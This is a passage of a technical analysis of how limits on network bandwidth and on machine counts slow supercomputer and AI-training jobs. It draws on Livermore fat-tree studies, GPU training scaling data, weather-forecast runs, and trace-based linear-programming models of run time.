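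The usage data matter because small jobs send less traffic through the upper levels of the tree. Jain and colleagues cite the study for the observation that a few production programs take up much of a typical centre's time, each on 5 to 30% of the machines. *An Evaluation of the CORAL Interconnects* (Zimmer, Atchley and colleagues, 2019) summarises the study's conclusion that a 2:1 taper is enough on machines without GPUs for "capacity" work, meaning jobs that use less than 20% of a system.

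"Enough" has a precise meaning for a buyer with a fixed budget. Suppose a taper saves a share s of the system's cost, and each machine then does a share d less work. The same budget buys 1/(1 − s) times as many machines, so the total work done changes by a factor of

(1 − d) / (1 − s)

This is greater than 1 whenever d is smaller than s, so the taper is worth having if the percentage of performance lost is smaller than the percentage of cost saved. The rule assumes that twice as many machines do twice as much work, which is reasonable for a long queue of separate jobs. The rule does not help someone who needs one job to finish sooner.

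### Replaying a program on a network that does not exist

Turning off switches cannot show how a program would run with faster links or processors. To study that, Jain and colleagues, most of them also at Livermore, used TraceR-CODES, a simulator that works by trace replay. The program first runs on an existing machine with a small added library that records every call to the message-passing library (MPI) and the time between calls. Recording slows the program by less than 5%.

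The TraceR part then goes through the record of each process. For each stretch of computing, it advances that process's clock by the recorded time, or by a tenth of it if the imagined processor is ten times as fast. For each collective operation, it generates the individual messages that an MPI library would send. It also follows MPI's rule that small messages leave at once while large ones wait until the receiver is ready.

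The CODES part cuts each message into 4-kilobyte packets and passes them from switch to switch, with a delay of 90 nanoseconds at each. If two packets need the same link, one waits, so the simulation includes congestion, which LogGP leaves out, without needing a separate formula. Overlap between computation and communication needs no formula either, because the simulated processor can keep working while the network moves data.

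Jain and colleagues compared the predictions with real runs on Quartz. For pF3D, which simulates laser experiments at the National Ignition Facility, they tried six arrangements of processes on 512 cores, and the prediction errors ranged from −0.6% to 3.5%. They ran Atratus, a radiation code limited mainly by latency, on 32 to 1,024 cores. Its errors were below 3% up to 512 cores and reached 5.3% at 1,024.

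These small errors give limited assurance about predictions for a bandwidth cap. pF3D spent 20 to 25% of its time communicating, so if the whole 3.5% error came from the network model, communication time was wrong by 14 to 18%. That error would matter more if a cap made communication take up most of the run time. The largest run needed only about 30 machines, roughly as many as one leaf switch connects, so the tests may have put little traffic on the tapered links. All the tests used Quartz's existing network, so they did not compare a predicted change in run time with one measured after a real change in bandwidth.

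A trace also fixes the program's behaviour. *Simulation-based Optimization and Sensibility Analysis of MPI Applications* (2021) points out that a slight change to a program's communication can make its trace inaccurate, and that recording a trace takes a large machine. Under a severe cap, users would rewrite their programs to send less, and a replay of the old trace would then overstate the slowdown. The alternative is to run the program itself on a simulated machine. The same paper used this method to predict the run time of HPL, a standard supercomputer benchmark, to within a few percent, but only after modelling the differences in speed between machines and the random variation within each.

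### Faster processors need a better network

Jain and colleagues used the simulator to compare six networks for a system of about 4,500 machines. The worst gave each machine one link of 100 Gb/s and the best gave it two of 200 Gb/s, four times the bandwidth, and both were full fat trees. The simulated jobs had 16,384 processes on 1,024 machines, and the processors were 2 to 50 times as fast as one 18-core chip of the type in Quartz. A Quartz machine has two such chips, so the twofold case is close to Quartz.

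The percentages below are the gaps between the worst and best networks. The slowdowns in brackets are calculated by treating each percentage as a share of the worst network's run time, which fits the throughput figures in the same paper.

| Program | 2× faster computing | 10× faster | 50× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury (particle transport) | 47% (1.9) | 66% (2.9) | 72% (3.6) |
| Qbox (molecular dynamics) | 9% (1.1) | 51% (2.0) | 67% (3.0) |
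| MILC (particle physics) | 1% (1.01) | 21% (1.3) | 65% (2.9) |
| pF3D (laser and plasma) | 7% (1.08) | 25% (1.3) | 49% (2.0) |
| ParaDiS (deformation of metals) | 1% (1.01) | 5% (1.05) | 18% (1.2) |
| Atratus (radiation) | 1% (1.01) | 2% (1.02) | 8% (1.09) |

No slowdown exceeds 4, the most a fourfold cut in bandwidth can cause. The gap grows because faster processors raise the threshold bandwidth. Atratus is barely affected because it sends mostly small messages to nearby processes.

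The two simple formulas for overlap provide a check on the simulator. MILC's slowdown is about 1.27 at tenfold speed. If its communication takes four times as long on the worst network, the formula for no overlap predicts a slowdown of 1.06 at twofold speed and 2.0 at fiftyfold, while the formula for perfect overlap predicts 1.0 and 4.0. The simulated values, 1.01 and 2.9, lie between these predictions. The formulas would therefore have put MILC in the right range from one measurement, but at fiftyfold speed the top of that range is twice the bottom.

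A test of the network with MILC in 2017 would have found almost no effect, a result that would have been badly wrong for later hardware. Livermore's next large machine, Sierra, has four GPUs in each node. Zimmer and colleagues put each GPU at 7 trillion operations per second, which makes a node's peak speed about 47 times that of the single chip in the simulations. Few programs reach peak speed, but the fiftyfold column was plausible.

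The paper also reports runs it describes as strong scaling, in which the same 16,384 processes ran on 256, 1,024 or 4,096 machines. At twofold speed, the network made little difference to how well most programs scaled. Only pF3D and Qbox gained from better links, by up to 27% in speedup. At tenfold speed, all programs scaled less well, especially on the worst network. Hypre (a library for solving equations), MILC, pF3D and Qbox scaled better with more bandwidth, and Mercury and Qbox scaled better on full trees than on tapered ones.

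These runs probably understate the performance loss. The number of processes stayed the same, so each machine held fewer of them, and its computing and traffic fell together. In ordinary strong scaling, a user splits the same computation into smaller pieces, which raises the communication-to-computation ratio.

### The retest on Quartz

In *Testing the Limits of Tapered Fat Tree Networks* (2019), Taffet, Rao and colleagues used Quartz to check Livermore's decision. They ran three programs from the 2016 study: AMG, which solves systems of linear equations; UMT, which simulates radiation; and pF3D. These programs were more likely than most to show a loss, because two had suffered most from tapering in the earlier study and the third was among the most sensitive to latency.

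The researchers reserved the cluster so that the only interference came from their own tests. Small jobs ran on about 30 machines, roughly the number on one leaf switch, and large jobs ran on 224. In some tests they spread a small job over two, three or six leaf switches, or chose machines at random. In others they ran a "bully" alongside the job, a program that only floods the network. One kind of bully sent large messages to the neighbouring leaf switch, from 10 machines per switch in a light version and 17 in a heavy one. Another sent traffic across the middle of the network. A third sent messages from seven leaf switches to an eighth, as happens when many machines write to storage at once.

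They then disabled half of each leaf switch's upward links, leaving 8 links for 32 machines, a taper of 4:1. They repeated the large runs for AMG and UMT, but lost the results for pF3D because of a configuration error.

The table shows the percentage loss in performance. The first three columns of figures compare each test at 2:1 with a run of the same program at 2:1 without interference. The last two compare each test at 4:1 with the same test at 2:1. A plus sign marks a gain.

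| Test | AMG, 2:1 | UMT, 2:1 | pF3D, 2:1 | AMG, 4:1 against 2:1 | UMT, 4:1 against 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | – | – | – | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Small job over six leaf switches | 2.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 | – | – |
| Large job on random machines | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Light traffic to next leaf switch | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Heavy traffic to next leaf switch | 1.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
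| Heavy traffic across the middle | 6.5 | 1.9 | +0.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Many switches sending to one | 0.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

At 2:1, only two losses exceeded 3%, both for AMG, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. At 4:1, performance was typically another 1 to 2% lower, but AMG lost 7.4% under heavy neighbouring traffic.

The light bully shows why the second halving did more harm. Its ten machines per leaf switch can send at most ten links' worth of data. At 2:1, that uses 62.5% of the capacity of the 16 upward links and leaves room for AMG. At 4:1, it is 125% of what the 8 remaining links can carry, so a queue forms. AMG's loss from the same bully then rises from 0.7% to 3.2% of its undisturbed speed.

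Two loss figures for random placement at 4:1 look doubtful. The paper lists losses of 7.72% for AMG and 1.54% for UMT relative to an undisturbed run at 4:1. These are identical to its figures for heavy neighbouring traffic, and its other results imply losses of only about 2.0% and 0.3% respectively.

The 2:1 columns do not directly measure the performance loss from the taper, because the undisturbed runs also used the tapered network. This does not matter for small jobs, whose undisturbed runs stayed within one leaf switch. For large jobs, the baseline could already include some loss, but the 4:1 results suggest that it was small. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds twice as much transfer time per byte as going from a full tree to 2:1. In the longest-chain model, the same increase in transfer time per byte adds at least as much run time at low bandwidth as at high bandwidth. If AMG lost 1.4% going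 from 2:1 to 4:1, it should have lost at most about 0.7% going from a full tree to 2:1.

Runs under everyday conditions support the same conclusion. Taffet, Karlin and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Fat-Tree Network Locality on Application Performance*, also submitted the three programs to Quartz's normal queue, where the programs shared the network with other users' jobs. The average losses were between 0.2% and 2.9%, but AMG's runs varied enough to matter to a user with a deadline. With one arrangement of its processes, three of five runs came within 0.3% of the undisturbed speed and the other two were about 6% slower.

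### Loss against cost saved

Taffet and colleagues estimate that going from 2:1 to 4:1 would save 3 to 4% of the whole system's cost, because it halves the optical cables and large upper switches. They put this at about half the saving from the earlier move to 2:1, which was therefore roughly 6 to 8%. Nearly all the performance losses at 2:1 were well below that. AMG's loss came close, at 6.5%, but only when traffic was deliberately generated across the whole network. Livermore spent the savings on more machines, so the cluster as a whole almost certainly did more work than it would have with a full tree. *Application Performance Impact on Trimming of a Full Fat Tree InfiniBand Fabric* reached the same conclusion about a 2:1 taper for a different set of programs.

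The case against 4:1 is weaker than the case for 2:1. Taffet and colleagues advise against 4:1, arguing that many jobs would be worse off. Averaged over the six tests, however, AMG lost 3.1% and UMT 1.1%, against a saving of 3 to 4%. A centre that mostly ran programs like UMT would save more than it lost, but one that ran many programs like AMG on a busy network might not.

Whether a taper is worthwhile also depends on the speed of the processors. Jain and colleagues give costs, and simulated throughput for a mix of jobs when computing is ten times faster. With two 100 Gb/s links per machine, a 2:1 taper would save 6.5% of the system's cost but lose 15% of its throughput, so it would not be worthwhile. With two 200 Gb/s links, it would save 9% and lose 11%, which is nearly break-even. These results assume that the basic network makes up 10% of the system's cost. Taffet and colleagues say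 that a network can make up as much as 25%, and at that share tapering would save more.

Zimmer and colleagues describe two GPU machines, Sierra at Livermore and Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that use the same processors and network parts but differ in whether the network is tapered. Livermore reanalysed the 2016 study for Sierra's expected work, again chose a taper of 2:1 and spent the savings on more nodes. On its previous large machine, jobs that used a quarter of the system or less had taken 70% of the computing time. Oak Ridge built a full tree because Summit is meant for jobs that use 20 to 100% of the machine, many of them with bandwidth-heavy methods. Summit also has six GPUs per node instead of four, which increases the demand for data.

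Even a full tree delivers less than its peak bandwidth. In a test across the middle of Summit's network, Zimmer and colleagues measured 34% of peak when packets followed fixed routes and 83% when switches could steer them around congestion. The choice of routing changed bandwidth by more than the nominal factor of two from a 2:1 taper. Quartz used fixed routes, so better routing might have reduced some of the losses there.

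### Why time spent communicating did not predict the loss

On Quartz, the share of time that programs spent communicating did not predict which of them would lose performance on a slower network. In the table below, the amount of data is the number of messages multiplied by their average size.

| Program | Share of time in MPI | Average message | Data moved | Largest loss at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
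| AMG | 26% | 4.8 kB | about 1.9 TB | 6.5% |
| UMT | 45% | 1.6 MB | about 1.9 TB | 1.9% |
| pF3D | 25% | 16 kB | about 2.6 TB | 0.5% |

UMT spent the most time in MPI but lost much less performance than AMG. AMG and pF3D spent almost the same share of their time in MPI, yet AMG was the most sensitive of the three and pF3D hardly changed. The amount of data moved didn't predict the loss any better, since pF3D moved the most.

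Taffet and colleagues traced pF3D's resilience to how its processes are placed on the machines. The program divides space into slabs, and its heaviest communication is a Fourier transform within each slab, which requires all the slab's processes to exchange data. In the test problem, each slab had 144 consecutively numbered processes. Quartz ran 36 processes per machine and filled the machines in order, so every slab occupied exactly four machines. These four usually shared a leaf switch, and when they did, the traffic between them never reached the tapered links. The x in the earlier condition was therefore close to zero for the largest part of pF3D's traffic.

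The share of time in MPI combines time spent on traffic that crosses the capped boundary with time spent on traffic that stays inside it. It also includes time a process spends waiting for a slower partner to finish computing, which has nothing to do with bandwidth. Estimating the effect of a cap requires counting the bytes that cross the boundary and finding out whether other work waits for them.

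AMG's losses probably come more from delay than from limited bandwidth. It sends hundreds of millions of mostly small messages, and many steps cannot continue until every process has contributed to a sum, so all the processes wait when one small message queues behind another job's large ones. The earlier finding that programs with small messages tolerate a bandwidth cap therefore holds only if the cap doesn't leave the link congested with other jobs' traffic.

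Tests that contain only communication exaggerate the loss. pF3D spends three quarters of its time computing and a quarter communicating, so if communication became twice as slow, the program would take at most 1.25 times as long, whereas a test of its communication alone would take twice as long. All three programs also overlap some communication with computing, which can reduce the loss further. Generic communication tests often send data between distant machines, whereas pF3D's heaviest traffic stays among four neighbours.

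Simulations that leave out computing can greatly exaggerate the network's effect on performance. Jain and colleagues found that the best network improved ParaDiS by 51% with all computing removed, but by only 1% with computing at twice the speed of the reference chip. They treat the communication-only results as an upper bound on the benefit of a better network. For the same reason, such results are an upper bound on the performance loss from a worse one.

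However, this tolerance can disappear if placement changes. In the simulations at tenfold computing speed, pF3D's gap between the worst and best networks was 25% when it ran alone on neighbouring machines. The gap rose to 51% when 17 jobs shared the system, each scattered across it in small clusters. Both the scattering and interference from the other jobs contributed to the increase. *APHiD*, by Michelogiannakis, Ibrahim and colleagues, describes a way to improve placement by grouping the tasks that exchange the most data and putting each group under one switch. In its simulations of tapered trees, this improved performance by more than 50% over random placement.

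Users may prefer a faster placement even if it puts more traffic on the network. Taffet and colleagues also tried assigning processes to machines in turn, so that neighbours ended up on different machines. This increased network traffic, but pF3D ran about 10% faster. The network card could move data between two machines at 10.5 GB/s, whereas the software for passing data between processes on one machine reached only 8.3 GB/s. With this arrangement pF3D was no longer immune, and lost 1.5% of its performance when spread over three leaf switches. If a cap forced its users back to the local arrangement, they would lose the 10% advantage, and a test of the local arrangement alone would not show this.

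### Larger cuts, with nothing saved

The Quartz results cover a twofold and a fourfold reduction in the bandwidth above the leaf switches. The proposals for AI pods would cut bandwidth much more. If 32 Quartz machines had to share a single 1 Mb/s link, the restricted setting suggested for one type of switch, the taper would be 3.2 million to one. The losses of a few percent on Quartz, like the results of other tests of mild cuts, are almost no help in estimating the loss from such a severe cut.

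The cost test also changes. Livermore chose how much bandwidth to give up and spent the savings on more machines. An operator who already owns a full network has no savings to spend. A buyer of a new machine can save at most the whole cost of the network. If the network is 25% of the system's cost, that saving would make up for a slowdown by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33. At 10%, the limit is 1.11. If a cap makes lawful jobs take twice as long, no saving on the network can compensate for it.

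Placement would still protect some programs under a drastic cap, but less completely. pF3D's Fourier transforms would fit inside any pod of four or more Quartz machines. But the program also passes simulated laser light from slab to slab, and slabs in different pods would have to send that data over the capped link. This smaller flow made no measurable difference on Quartz, but it could determine the run time after a bandwidth cut of a hundredfold or more.

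## Limiting the number of machines in GPU training and weather forecasting

Capping the number of machines (nodes) delays a job, as capping bandwidth does, but it usually saves machine time instead of wasting it. The machines the job no longer uses can do other work.

Amdahl's formula shows both effects. The earlier example program, with 1% serial work, runs 91 times as fast on 1,024 nodes as on one, and 72 times as fast on 256. A cap of 256 nodes therefore makes it take 1.26 times as long. But the cap also cuts machine time per result by 68%, because a result that takes one node an hour uses 256/72, or about 3.6, node-hours on 256 nodes, compared with 1,024/91, or about 11.2, on 1,024.

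For any job, if a cap lowers the number of nodes from N to M and causes a slowdown S, then

capped node-hours / uncapped node-hours = S·M/N

A bandwidth cap leaves the number of machines unchanged (M = N), so machine time per result rises by the full slowdown S. Under a node cap, S is normally at most N/M, because each of the M remaining machines can do the work of N/M of the original machines in turn. Machine time per result therefore does not rise, provided the job still fits in memory. Where S falls between 1 and N/M depends on how well the job scales, which has to be measured.

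### Throughput per GPU in training

Studies of AI training usually report scaling as throughput per GPU. If throughput per GPU stays constant as a job grows, limiting the job to a quarter of the GPUs makes it take four times as long and saves no GPU-hours. If throughput per GPU falls as the job grows, the limited job takes less than four times as long and uses fewer GPU-hours.

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) reports results from training a language model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100 GPUs. The training used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the model and collects the other slices over the network when it needs them. Beyond 128 GPUs, this communication took too long to overlap fully with computation. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU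 fell by 37%, while the power drawn by each GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts. With one-sixteenth as many GPUs, a run capped at 128 would therefore take 10 times as long to train on the same amount of data, using 37% fewer GPU-hours and about a third less energy.

In those runs the batch, the data processed in one step, grew with the number of GPUs. With a fixed batch of 32 text sequences, the GPUs ran at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed on 2 nodes and at less than 15% on 32 nodes. Using 16 times as many GPUs raised throughput less than sixfold, so a cap at 2 nodes would cut GPU-hours by more than 60%. But the 32 nodes had 256 GPUs, so there was only one sequence for every eight GPUs, far less than in a large production run.

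Studies from 2026 found much flatter curves. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes training Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, on 32 to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens (word fragments). Throughput per GPU fell by only 20% over that range. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 2 trillion parameters on up to 12,288 GPUs, with a loss of 8% between 6,144 and 12,288 GPUs. The follow-up report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, give similar figures. In the table, TFLOP/s means trillions of arithmetic operations per second, and the slowdowns are calculated from the throughputs.

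| Model and source | Size, uncapped → capped | Throughput per GPU, uncapped → capped | Slowdown | Change in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Fernandez and colleagues | 2,048 → 128 GPUs | 63 → 100 (index) | 10 | −37% |
| 7B, *Tucano 2 Cool* | 64 → 4 nodes | 144 → 165 TFLOP/s | 14 | −13% |
| 70B, Coles and colleagues | 4,096 → 32 GPUs | 723 → about 904 tokens/s | 102 | −20% |
| 70B, *Apertus 1.5* | 512 → 256 nodes | about 675 → 750 tokens/s | 1.8 | −10% |
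| 2T, Fan and colleagues | 12,288 → 6,144 GPUs | 1,060 → 1,156 TFLOP/s | 1.8 | −8% |

Software explains part of the improvement since 2024. Fan and colleagues compared their method, which fetches each piece of the model just before the multiplication that needs it, with an existing version of fully sharded training on the same type of GPU. Between 256 and 1,024 GPUs, throughput per GPU on one model fell by 21% with the existing software and by 2% with theirs. Capping a 1,024-GPU job at 256 GPUs would therefore slow it by a factor of 3.2 with the existing software and 3.9 with theirs. The cap slows the job more with the better software because that software makes better use of the GPUs the cap removes.

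The delay can be prohibitive for large training runs. The main Apertus run used over 6 million GPU-hours in about three months. On 32 GPUs, it would need about 20% fewer GPU-hours but would still take 17 years.

A cap on nodes also needs a definition of a node, because the number of GPUs per node varies. Fernandez and colleagues used nodes of eight GPUs, while Fan and colleagues used nodes of four, so a limit of 16 nodes would allow 128 GPUs in the first case and 64 in the second. Fan and colleagues' system also had very fast links joining 72 GPUs across several nodes.

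### Jobs that no longer fit

The curve for Apertus starts at 32 GPUs because fewer GPUs did not have enough memory for the test, according to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025). Below such a minimum, the job cannot run without changes to the program. A bandwidth cap has no such minimum, since a job on a slow network still finishes eventually.

The minimum number of machines rises with the size of the problem. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) models GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each and finds that a language model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs at least 256 of them, and one with 29 trillion needs at least 2,048. For a global climate simulation on a 1 km grid, *FourCastNet* (2022) gives a minimum of about 1,000 nodes.

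Programmers can often lower these minimums. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a model with 120 billion parameters on a single node of eight GPUs. It processed 17,000 to 18,000 tokens per second, so a trillion tokens would take about 1.8 years. After considerable engineering work, a node cap below the old minimum would therefore have caused a long delay instead of preventing training. An estimate of the cap's effect should include that work too.

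### A forecast with a deadline

Delay matters most when a late result is worthless, as in weather forecasting. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, forecasts Alpine weather on a 1 km grid with the model ICON. It runs 11 slightly different versions of each forecast to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. Each version covers 33 hours and must finish within 3,000 seconds. Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues (2026), in *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)*, report a run time of 2,642 seconds on two nodes with four GPUs each.

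A cap at half of these eight GPUs would leave four, or one node. ICON scales well up to 12 GPUs in this configuration, so the run time would roughly double to about 5,300 seconds, and the forecast would miss its deadline. A cap at a quarter would leave two GPUs, and the forecast couldn't run because it needs at least four to fit in memory.

Yet any cap of two or more nodes per job would not affect the service, because the 11 versions run as separate jobs. If the rule instead treated the whole 42-node cluster as one job, a cap at half the cluster (21 nodes) would let ten of the 11 versions finish on time, and a cap at a quarter (ten nodes) would let five finish. MeteoSwiss would still have a forecast, but with a poorer estimate of its uncertainty.

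The margin can also change quickly. When MeteoSwiss introduced this system in May 2024, a forecast on two nodes took about 3,200 seconds, so each version ran on three. A two-node cap would have made forecasts miss their deadline then, but programmers later made the model fast enough to meet it on two.

Global forecasts need larger jobs. *Scaling IFS to 1 km and beyond* (Hadade, 2025) gives strong-scaling results for the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to Bauer (2016), the centre's operational target is a ten-day forecast in one hour. The table shows how long a ten-day forecast would take at the speeds Hadade reports for MareNostrum 5, a Spanish supercomputer.

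| Grid spacing | All nodes | About half | About a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 km | 7 min (256 nodes) | 12 min (128) | 23 min (64) |
| 2.8 km | 46 min (2,000 nodes) | 66 min (1,024) | 113 min (512) |

At a grid spacing of 9 km, which ECMWF introduced for its main forecast in 2016, a quarter of the nodes is easily enough to meet the target. At 2.8 km, a forecast on half the nodes misses the target by six minutes but uses 26% fewer node-hours. These times cover only the atmosphere, and a complete forecast with ocean and output would take longer. If ECMWF wanted a 2.8 km forecast but was capped at 1,024 nodes, it would have to speed up the program, accept a later forecast or use a coarser grid. A coarser grid would keep the forecast on time but show less detail, and a slowdown figure does not measure that loss.

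### Why small tests extrapolate badly

All these estimates start from a measured large run and follow the scaling curve down to the maximum number of machines allowed. An analyst without access to a large machine has to extrapolate up from small runs, which is much less reliable.

In ECMWF's tests on a 1.4 km grid, the model simulated 13 days of weather per day of computing on 400 nodes, 25 on 800, 32 on 1,200, 43 on 1,600 and 57 on 2,000. Amdahl's formula predicts 131 days per day on 6,000 nodes when fitted to the results for 400 and 2,000 nodes, and 104 when fitted by least squares to all five run times, both above the measured 97. When fitted to the results for 400 and 6,000 nodes, the formula predicts every speed in between to within 12%.

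The part of the run time that Amdahl's formula treats as fixed changes with the number of machines. ECMWF's model repeatedly converts its data between grid points and waves, and each conversion requires many machines to exchange data. On MareNostrum 5, these conversions took 25% of the run time on 400 nodes and 41% on 6,000. Some communication also takes longer as machines are added. For example, a ring all-reduce on N machines needs 2(N − 1) messages in succession. At 4 microseconds each, they take 0.25 milliseconds on 32 machines and 33 milliseconds on 4,096. Amdahl's formula has no term for this increase, so its speedup never falls as machines are added. In the model used by *Scaling Intelligence*, however, throughput on a current type of cluster peaks at 16,384 GPUs and then declines.

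Large runs may also use different algorithms from small ones. The Tucano team set its communication library to use a tree for runs on more than 32 nodes. The number of successive steps grows much more slowly in a tree than in a ring. Fernandez and colleagues had to use a ring for the operation that collects slices of the model, because the library offered no alternative. A small test can therefore overestimate the performance loss for one collective operation and underestimate it for another.

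Load imbalance also grows with the number of machines. *Scalability of weather prediction models* (Hatfield, 2026) names it as one of the two main limits on parallel speed. A step ends only when the slowest machine has finished. If each machine stalls at random in one step out of 10,000, a job on 100 machines stalls in 1% of its steps and a job on 10,000 machines in 63%. Fan and colleagues observed this kind of waiting in the existing software. At 512 GPUs, one part of the exposed communication varied between 0.39 and 0.93 seconds from step to step, and nearly all the difference came from waiting for the last GPU in a group to be ready.

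Other losses appear suddenly. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), efficiency on the Aurora supercomputer fell by 3% between 384 and 768 GPU tiles. It then dropped to about 90% above a thousand tiles and stayed there up to 12,288, so a steady decline fitted to the small runs would not have predicted the drop or the plateau. Coles and colleagues traced one slowdown at large node counts to a software fault that delayed control messages when the network was congested.

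Tests on very few machines may show no measurable loss to extrapolate from. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) found throughput per GPU constant to within about 1% on 4, 8 and 16 GPUs. Ordinary measurement noise is enough to hide the difference between a 1% loss and a 0.1% loss at 16 GPUs. If the true loss were 1%, Amdahl's formula would predict that each GPU keeps 22% of its throughput at 4,096 GPUs. If it were 0.1%, the prediction would be 75%.

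Using a scaling curve to estimate run time on fewer machines is safer than using it to estimate run time on more, because the large job's measured run time already includes congestion, waiting and faults, and a smaller job usually has less of each. The main risk is that the smaller set of machines has too little memory for the job. Users may also adapt the program to fewer machines, in which case the measured curve overstates the delay.

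### Both caps at once

A treaty could limit both bandwidth and the number of machines. Multiplying the two separate slowdowns usually overestimates the combined effect. In the earlier example, a step has 0.9 seconds of computing and 0.1 seconds of communication. With a quarter of the machines and the same total work, each machine computes for 3.6 seconds, but communication time hardly changes in a ring all-reduce of long messages.

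| Cap | Step time, no overlap | Slowdown | Step time, perfect overlap | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 s | 1.0 | 0.9 s | 1.0 |
| a quarter of the machines | 3.7 s | 3.7 | 3.6 s | 4.0 |
| a tenth of the bandwidth | 1.9 s | 1.9 | 1.0 s | 1.1 |
| both | 4.6 s | 4.6 | 3.6 s | 4.0 |

Without overlap, multiplying would give 7.0 instead of 4.6. The node cap gives each machine more computing per byte, so the bandwidth cap matters less. *The Life of a Token* (2026) shows a similar effect on a small scale, although the work per GPU stayed the same. All-reduce took about 15% of each training step on two GPUs and 24% on seven. If that time was all data transfer and none of it overlapped with computing, a tenfold cut in bandwidth would slow training by a factor of 2.4 on two GPUs and 3.2 on seven.

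Fully sharded training can be an exception. With fewer GPUs and the same batch, each GPU may have to process its share in several portions because of limited memory. Fan and colleagues note that the GPU then collects the model's slices again for every portion, unless it has enough memory to keep them. If communication and computing both take four times as long, the two slowdowns in the example multiply, to 4 × 1.9 = 7.6.

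Larger portions avoid this. Fan and colleagues give a formula for mixture-of-experts models, whose separate sub-networks are called experts. Setting the time to collect an expert's parameters equal to the time to compute with them gives a threshold bandwidth of

B* = b·(1 − 1/r)·F / (2s)

where b is the number of bytes per parameter, r the number of GPUs that share the expert's parameters, F the computing speed and s the number of tokens the expert processes at a time. Suppose b is 1, r is 4 and F is 2,000 TFLOP/s. With 8,192 tokens the threshold is 92 gigabytes per second, close to the nominal 100 on the network they used. With 16,384 tokens it falls to 46. An operator with enough spare memory could thus offset a halving of bandwidth by doubling the portions.

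A strict bandwidth cap can also make a node cap redundant. In the example with perfect overlap, adding machines shortens the step until there are nine times the original number, when computing takes only as long as communication. After a tenfold cut in bandwidth, that point comes at 0.9 times the original number, so a node cap at or above that level doesn't lengthen the step any further. Faster chips also lower the number of machines at which this happens if the network doesn't speed up to match. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a smaller maximum efficient cluster size for H100s than for the older, slower A100s.

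For a job with a deadline, however, a cap on bandwidth and a cap on the number of machines can each block the workaround for the other. Communication takes about 8% of the run time in MeteoSwiss's forecasts. If all of it were data transfer over capped links and none overlapped with computing, a fivefold cut in bandwidth would raise the run time on two nodes from 2,642 to about 3,490 seconds, which would miss the deadline. Moving to three nodes, which a two-node cap would prevent, would bring the run time back to about 2,680 seconds, assuming that everything except communication took two-thirds as long.

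## Predicting AI workloads from recorded traces

A measured scaling curve shows how long a job takes on fewer machines, but not on a slower network. Trace replay can estimate run time on a slower network, as the simulator TraceR-CODES did for Livermore's scientific programs. In October 2026, Bonato and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Microsoft published a related method for AI jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs. Their method produces a curve of run time against bandwidth, which is needed to estimate the effect of a bandwidth cap.

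### From a recording to a graph

A GPU takes its work from several queues, called streams. The operations in one stream run in order, while different streams can run at the same time, so a GPU can compute and communicate at once. Nsight Systems, a profiler from the chip maker NVIDIA, records when each operation starts and ends. It does not normally record which GPUs take part in a collective operation, so the researchers record that information with a modified version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for such operations.

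*ATLAHS* (Shen, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) converts these recordings into a graph in four stages. The first stage finds which operations ran in each stream of each GPU, and when. The second links each stream's collective operations in order and counts the time between the end of one and the start of the next as computing.

The third stage, the most complex, replaces each collective operation with the individual sends, receives and calculations that NCCL carried out. The exact steps depend on NCCL's settings, such as the algorithm (ring or tree), the number of parallel channels and the size of the slices it cuts the data into. The fourth stage merges the graphs of all the GPUs in a machine. ATLAHS replaces transfers between these GPUs with fixed delays, because such transfers never reach the network between machines.

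The result is a graph. Its points are sends, receives and periods of computation, and its arrows show which steps must wait for others. For Grok, a mixture-of-experts model from xAI with 314 billion parameters, the graph of a job on 4,096 GPUs has more than 16 billion points and 20 billion arrows.

### From the graph to a linear program

A linear program asks for the smallest value of some quantity, given constraints that contain only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. The LogGP model turns each arrow of the graph into such a constraint. If a message has m bytes, the time at which the receiver can have it satisfies

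t_receive ≥ t_send + L + m·G + o

where L is the latency, G the gap per byte and o the overhead. The run time T has to be at least as late as the end of every step. The solver looks for the smallest T that satisfies all the constraints.

A small example shows how bandwidth enters. Machine A computes for 2 milliseconds and then sends 10 million bytes to machine B. Machine B computes for 3 milliseconds, waits for the message if it has not arrived, and then computes for another millisecond. Let s be the time at which this last piece of computing starts, and ignore latency and overhead. With times in milliseconds and G in nanoseconds per byte, the linear program is

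minimise T, subject to s ≥ 3, s ≥ 2 + 10·G and T ≥ s + 1

and its solution is

T = max(4, 3 + 10·G)

At 200 Gb/s, G is 0.04. The message arrives after 2.4 milliseconds, while B is still busy, and the run takes 4 milliseconds. The run still takes 4 milliseconds at 80 Gb/s, where G is 0.1. Below 80 Gb/s, B has to wait for the message, and at 20 Gb/s the run takes 7 milliseconds.

The graph of run time against G is flat at first and then rises in a straight line. The slope of the rising part is 10 million bytes, the amount of data on the chain of steps that determines the run time there. Bonato and colleagues call this slope the bandwidth sensitivity. A real job has many more chains, so its graph has more straight pieces, each steeper than the one before. The run time is therefore a convex, piecewise linear function of G.

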